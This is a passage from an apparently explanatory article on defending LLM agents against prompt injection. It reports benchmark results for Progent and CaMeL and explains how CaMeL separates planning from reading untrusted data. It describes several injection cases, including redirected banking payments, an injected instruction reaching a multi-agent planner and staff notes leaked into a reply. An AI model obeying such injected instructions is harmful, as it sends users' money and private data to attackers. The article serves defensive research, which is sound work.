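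A policy can also come from the user's request. In Progent, a language model writes a new policy for each task. Yu and colleagues tested it on the same banking tasks, where it reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6% and the agent completed 62.5% of harmless tasks. All 16 attacks that still succeeded involved requests such as "pay the bill", which did not name the recipient's account, so Progent had no basis for restricting which account was paid.

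Some banking payments were improper despite the 0.0% result. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent followed an injection but sent the money to someone the user had paid before. The policy allows this, and AgentDojo doesn't count it as a success for the attacker. The test conditions were also favourable because Yu and colleagues wrote the policies themselves, as AgentDojo has none. They revised the banking policy after it interfered with harmless tasks, though they did not look at attacked runs when doing so.

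CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, goes further and changes how the agent works. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes CaMeL as two language models and an interpreter. The first model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools will run and how data will pass between them. The second extracts values from the untrusted content but has no tools. The interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and tags each extracted value to track where it may go.

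In the earlier example, the program would read the inbox, find Peter's question, draft an answer and send it to Peter. The attacker's subject line would reach only the second model. It could distort the draft but not add another email to the program. If the recipient's address came from the inbox, the interpreter could refuse to use it based on its tag. This check is also a fixed rule on a tool call, but it uses the origin of the data, which a pattern scanner usually doesn't have.

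*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses CaMeL in a formal language for reasoning about information flow. In its worked example, an injection that succeeded against a simpler agent no longer works, and the correct message is sent. The theory describes how changing one input can affect an output, which gives a mathematical basis for rules that test tags.

According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL reduced AgentDojo task success by 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. In the best-known result, success was 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss in task success as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

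CaMeL's plan exists before any tool runs, so later work can check it in advance. *CaMeLoT* does this with temporal logic, a way of stating what must happen and in what order. These checks can require that something eventually happens, such as a confirmation after every payment, which an ordinary gate cannot enforce. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines systems with several agents and shows that an injected instruction can reach the planning model of an email agent directly, allowing the attacker to change the plan and obtain private data.

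CaMeL also still needs well-designed tools. With ticket 4127, the second model would still read the staff's notes along with the customer's message, so an injection could make it copy the notes into the draft reply. If the tool returned the notes in a separate field, the program could give the second model only the customer's message.
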